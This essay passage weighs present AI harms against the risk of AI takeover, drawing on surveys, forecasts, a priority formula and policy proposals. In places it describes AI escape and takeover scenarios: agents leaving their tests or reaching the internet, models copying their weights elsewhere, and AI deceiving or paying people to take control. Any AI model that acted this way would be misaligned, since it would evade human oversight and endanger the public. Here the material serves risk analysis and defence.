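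One result did suggest distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. In June, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points. The 95 percent interval for the June result, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a drop as large as the one in May, but not a small one.

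*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the paper, goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The participants were members of the public who gave their opinions after reading a few headlines, and none had to divide a budget or draft a law. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. A proper test would track grants, staff and legislative time before and after a surge of interest in extinction. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, summarises the results more carefully, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

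Newer polling fits the experiments but has the same limitation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Talk of extinction may also have been too ineffective, at least before 2026, to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not led to lasting public action, while nearby dangers such as losing a job raised more concern.

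That may be changing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt, and his resignation makes a marketing motive less likely. But sincere fear can still produce poor policy. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, complains that stories of rogue AI spread fear without showing a path to realistic laws. The experiments didn't test that complaint, and Butterick concedes that AI breaking out of its container is plausible.

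### Is takeover distant?

No large survey asks directly when a takeover might happen, so the nearest evidence is about when AI will reach various abilities. The answers in the table come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, together with published results of the first and fourth surveys. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.)

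| Who answered, and when | What they predicted | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting panel, April–May 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 |
| Forecasting panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, by a demanding definition | 2050 |
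| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | AI beats people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The first two answers are 69 years apart, although a machine that does every task better would seem able to take over every occupation. Such forecasts evidently depend heavily on the wording. They have also changed quickly, since researchers had put the first date at 2060 only a year before they put it at 2047. The forecasts also depend on who answers. Epoch AI describes the forecasters in the last row as, roughly, junior AI professionals of a kind common in AI safety, and people who expect drastic change may be more likely to join such a survey.

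The record so far suggests that experts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 81 percent or more. AI solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar miss on a hard programming test. The median expert expected a score of 33 percent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasters with short timelines did better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks in 2025, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. However, one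 year of accurate benchmark predictions is only weak evidence for forecasts about dates several years away.

People have also mistakenly cited 23 percent as experts' estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction that the experts had estimated what share of their fellow panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

Some researchers now think the danger is close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Others would still say it is decades away. These forecasts vary too widely to call the danger either distant or imminent with confidence.

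### A priority calculation

To compare two uses of the same money, multiply three numbers:

$$V=p\,S\,a$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the harm, $S$ is its size in lives, and $a$ is the share of the expected harm that the extra effort would avert. Suppose the extra effort costs $1 billion, existing AI will contribute to 100,000 deaths over the next ten years, and the money would prevent 5 percent of them. The harm is assumed to be certain, so $p$ is 1 and $V$ is 5,000 lives.

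Now suppose that a takeover would on average kill half of the 8 billion people alive, since some takeovers would kill everyone and others nobody. Suppose also that $1 billion would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. Then

$$V=p\times 4\times10^{9}\times10^{-4}=400{,}000\,p$$

The two uses of the money are equal when $p$ is 1.25 percent. Below that, present harms should come first. (All these inputs are invented. Only the way the ranking shifts matters.)

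Estimates of $p$ vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in 2023 about the chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. The audience at a later Harvard event gave a median of about 50 percent, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, also puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

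Counting future people changes the result further. Suppose that 100 billion people would be born over the coming centuries, and that a takeover would on average prevent half of those lives. If each future life counts $w$ times as much as that of a person alive today, then $S$ becomes $4\times10^{9}+w\times5\times10^{10}$. The table shows how many lives a billion dollars would save, compared with 5,000 for present harms.

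| Probability of takeover | Future people don't count | They count a tenth as much | They count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 900 | 5,400 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 45,000 | 270,000 |
| 16% | 64,000 | 144,000 | 864,000 |

If the chance of takeover is 5 percent, preventing it comes first even for someone who gives future people no weight, but the case for working on it depends on an unusual concern for people who haven't been born if the chance is 0.1 percent.

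Two of the inputs are much less certain than the table suggests. One is $a$. If $1 billion removed only a millionth of the risk, every figure would be a hundred times smaller, and present harms would come first in every cell but one. There is little evidence on how much risk $1 billion would remove. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical countermeasures, the number dropped to five. But the experts were judging whole packages of countermeasures, not the effect of the next $1 billion, and they counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction. The five remaining risks don't all belong to one camp, since they include inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and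 dangerous capabilities.

The other unreliable input is $p$. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X". If $p$ were as low as the second answer, takeover would rank below present harms in every case in the table. AI researchers may be more consistent, but their 5 percent shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

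The formula also describes only the next billion dollars. As either problem gets more funding, people use up the best opportunities and $a$ falls, so even someone who is sure which problem is bigger should usually want to fund both.

### Why delay matters less than it seems

A takeover in 2050 would do as much damage as one in 2030, so a later date lowers the priority of preventing takeover only if it changes one of the formula's three numbers. Delay may lower $a$, because researchers in the 2040s will know what the dangerous systems look like and could make today's work redundant. It may just as well raise $a$, because treaties, training and basic research take decades to produce results. Caring less about later harm makes little difference, since a discount of 1 percent a year reduces the weight of harm twenty years later by only 18 percent.

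Richards and colleagues' comparison with asteroid strikes doesn't justify waiting either. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids decades before a possible impact because deflecting one requires years of warning.

Planning only for the even-odds date can also mean overlooking an earlier danger. In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would do every task better than humans by 2047, and a 10 percent chance that it would by 2027. If preparation takes ten years, being ready by 2047 means starting by 2037, but being ready by 2027 would have required starting by 2017.

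### Measures that serve both aims

Several measures would help whichever danger turns out to be greater:

- **Computer security.** Patched software is harder for criminals to break into, and harder for escaped AI agents too. Protecting a model's weights stops thieves and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.
- **Incident reporting.** Regulators can learn about fraud and wrongful decisions as well as agents that leave their tests, provided the rules also cover small harms that add up.
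- **Outside testing.** Independent experts can check a model for bias and bad medical advice as well as for hacking and deception.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Officials knew of the legal doubts about Robodebt, and staff at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

New York has begun to try some of these measures. 高智谋's *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese report on a New York City Council hearing, says the state requires AI companies to register from November 2026 and to report major safety incidents within 72 hours. Bills before the council would require outside experts to review AI systems before anyone sells or uses them in the city, require every AI tool to have an emergency stop, and reward whistleblowers. The proposed fine is $25,000, which is trivial for a company that earns billions.

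At the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, warned that technology companies that kept control of AI might use it to become dictators or oligarchs. His warning resembles El Louadi's complaint about the concentration of power, although the two disagree about almost everything else.

Other measures against present harms do compete with measures against superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would take years of diplomacy and do little for victims of fraud committed with existing models. A fund for people whom a faulty program has wrongly accused would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Laws on how AI affects copyright or jobs need the same committees and officials as laws on dangerous research. Restrictions on open models can put the two aims in conflict, since they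 may keep dangerous abilities from spreading but give the largest companies more power.

Support for slowing AI development is no longer marginal. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### A position between the camps

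Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, habits and organisations. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

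Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics, but go on to ask how to make trials faster. On risk, they favour many defences, of which aligning AI is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This position is more demanding than "present harms first", because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

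The best reply is that bottlenecks slow AI only where it needs people's cooperation. A hospital has to choose to adopt a new tool, but AI agents inside a laboratory could improve their successors or break into other computers without waiting for society to adopt anything. Narayanan partly agrees. In a note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he argues that AI can take over most well-defined tasks while people keep control by doing the work in between, and that this human bottleneck is essential. But he thinks people could lose that control if AI research became a fully closed loop, and he would rather regulate that loop than limit compute.

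*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates doubts about where AI is heading from doubts about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can reject the dates given by those who expect superintelligence soon and still accept the direction they predict. That position is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view of how quickly ordinary businesses will change, but it gives little reason to delay work on preventing an AI takeover.

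Resilience protects against some harms better than others. Society can recover from a wave of fraud and use what it learns against the next one. Against an AI takeover, resilience has to work beforehand, by leaving AI agents fewer unpatched computers to occupy and fewer people they can deceive or pay.
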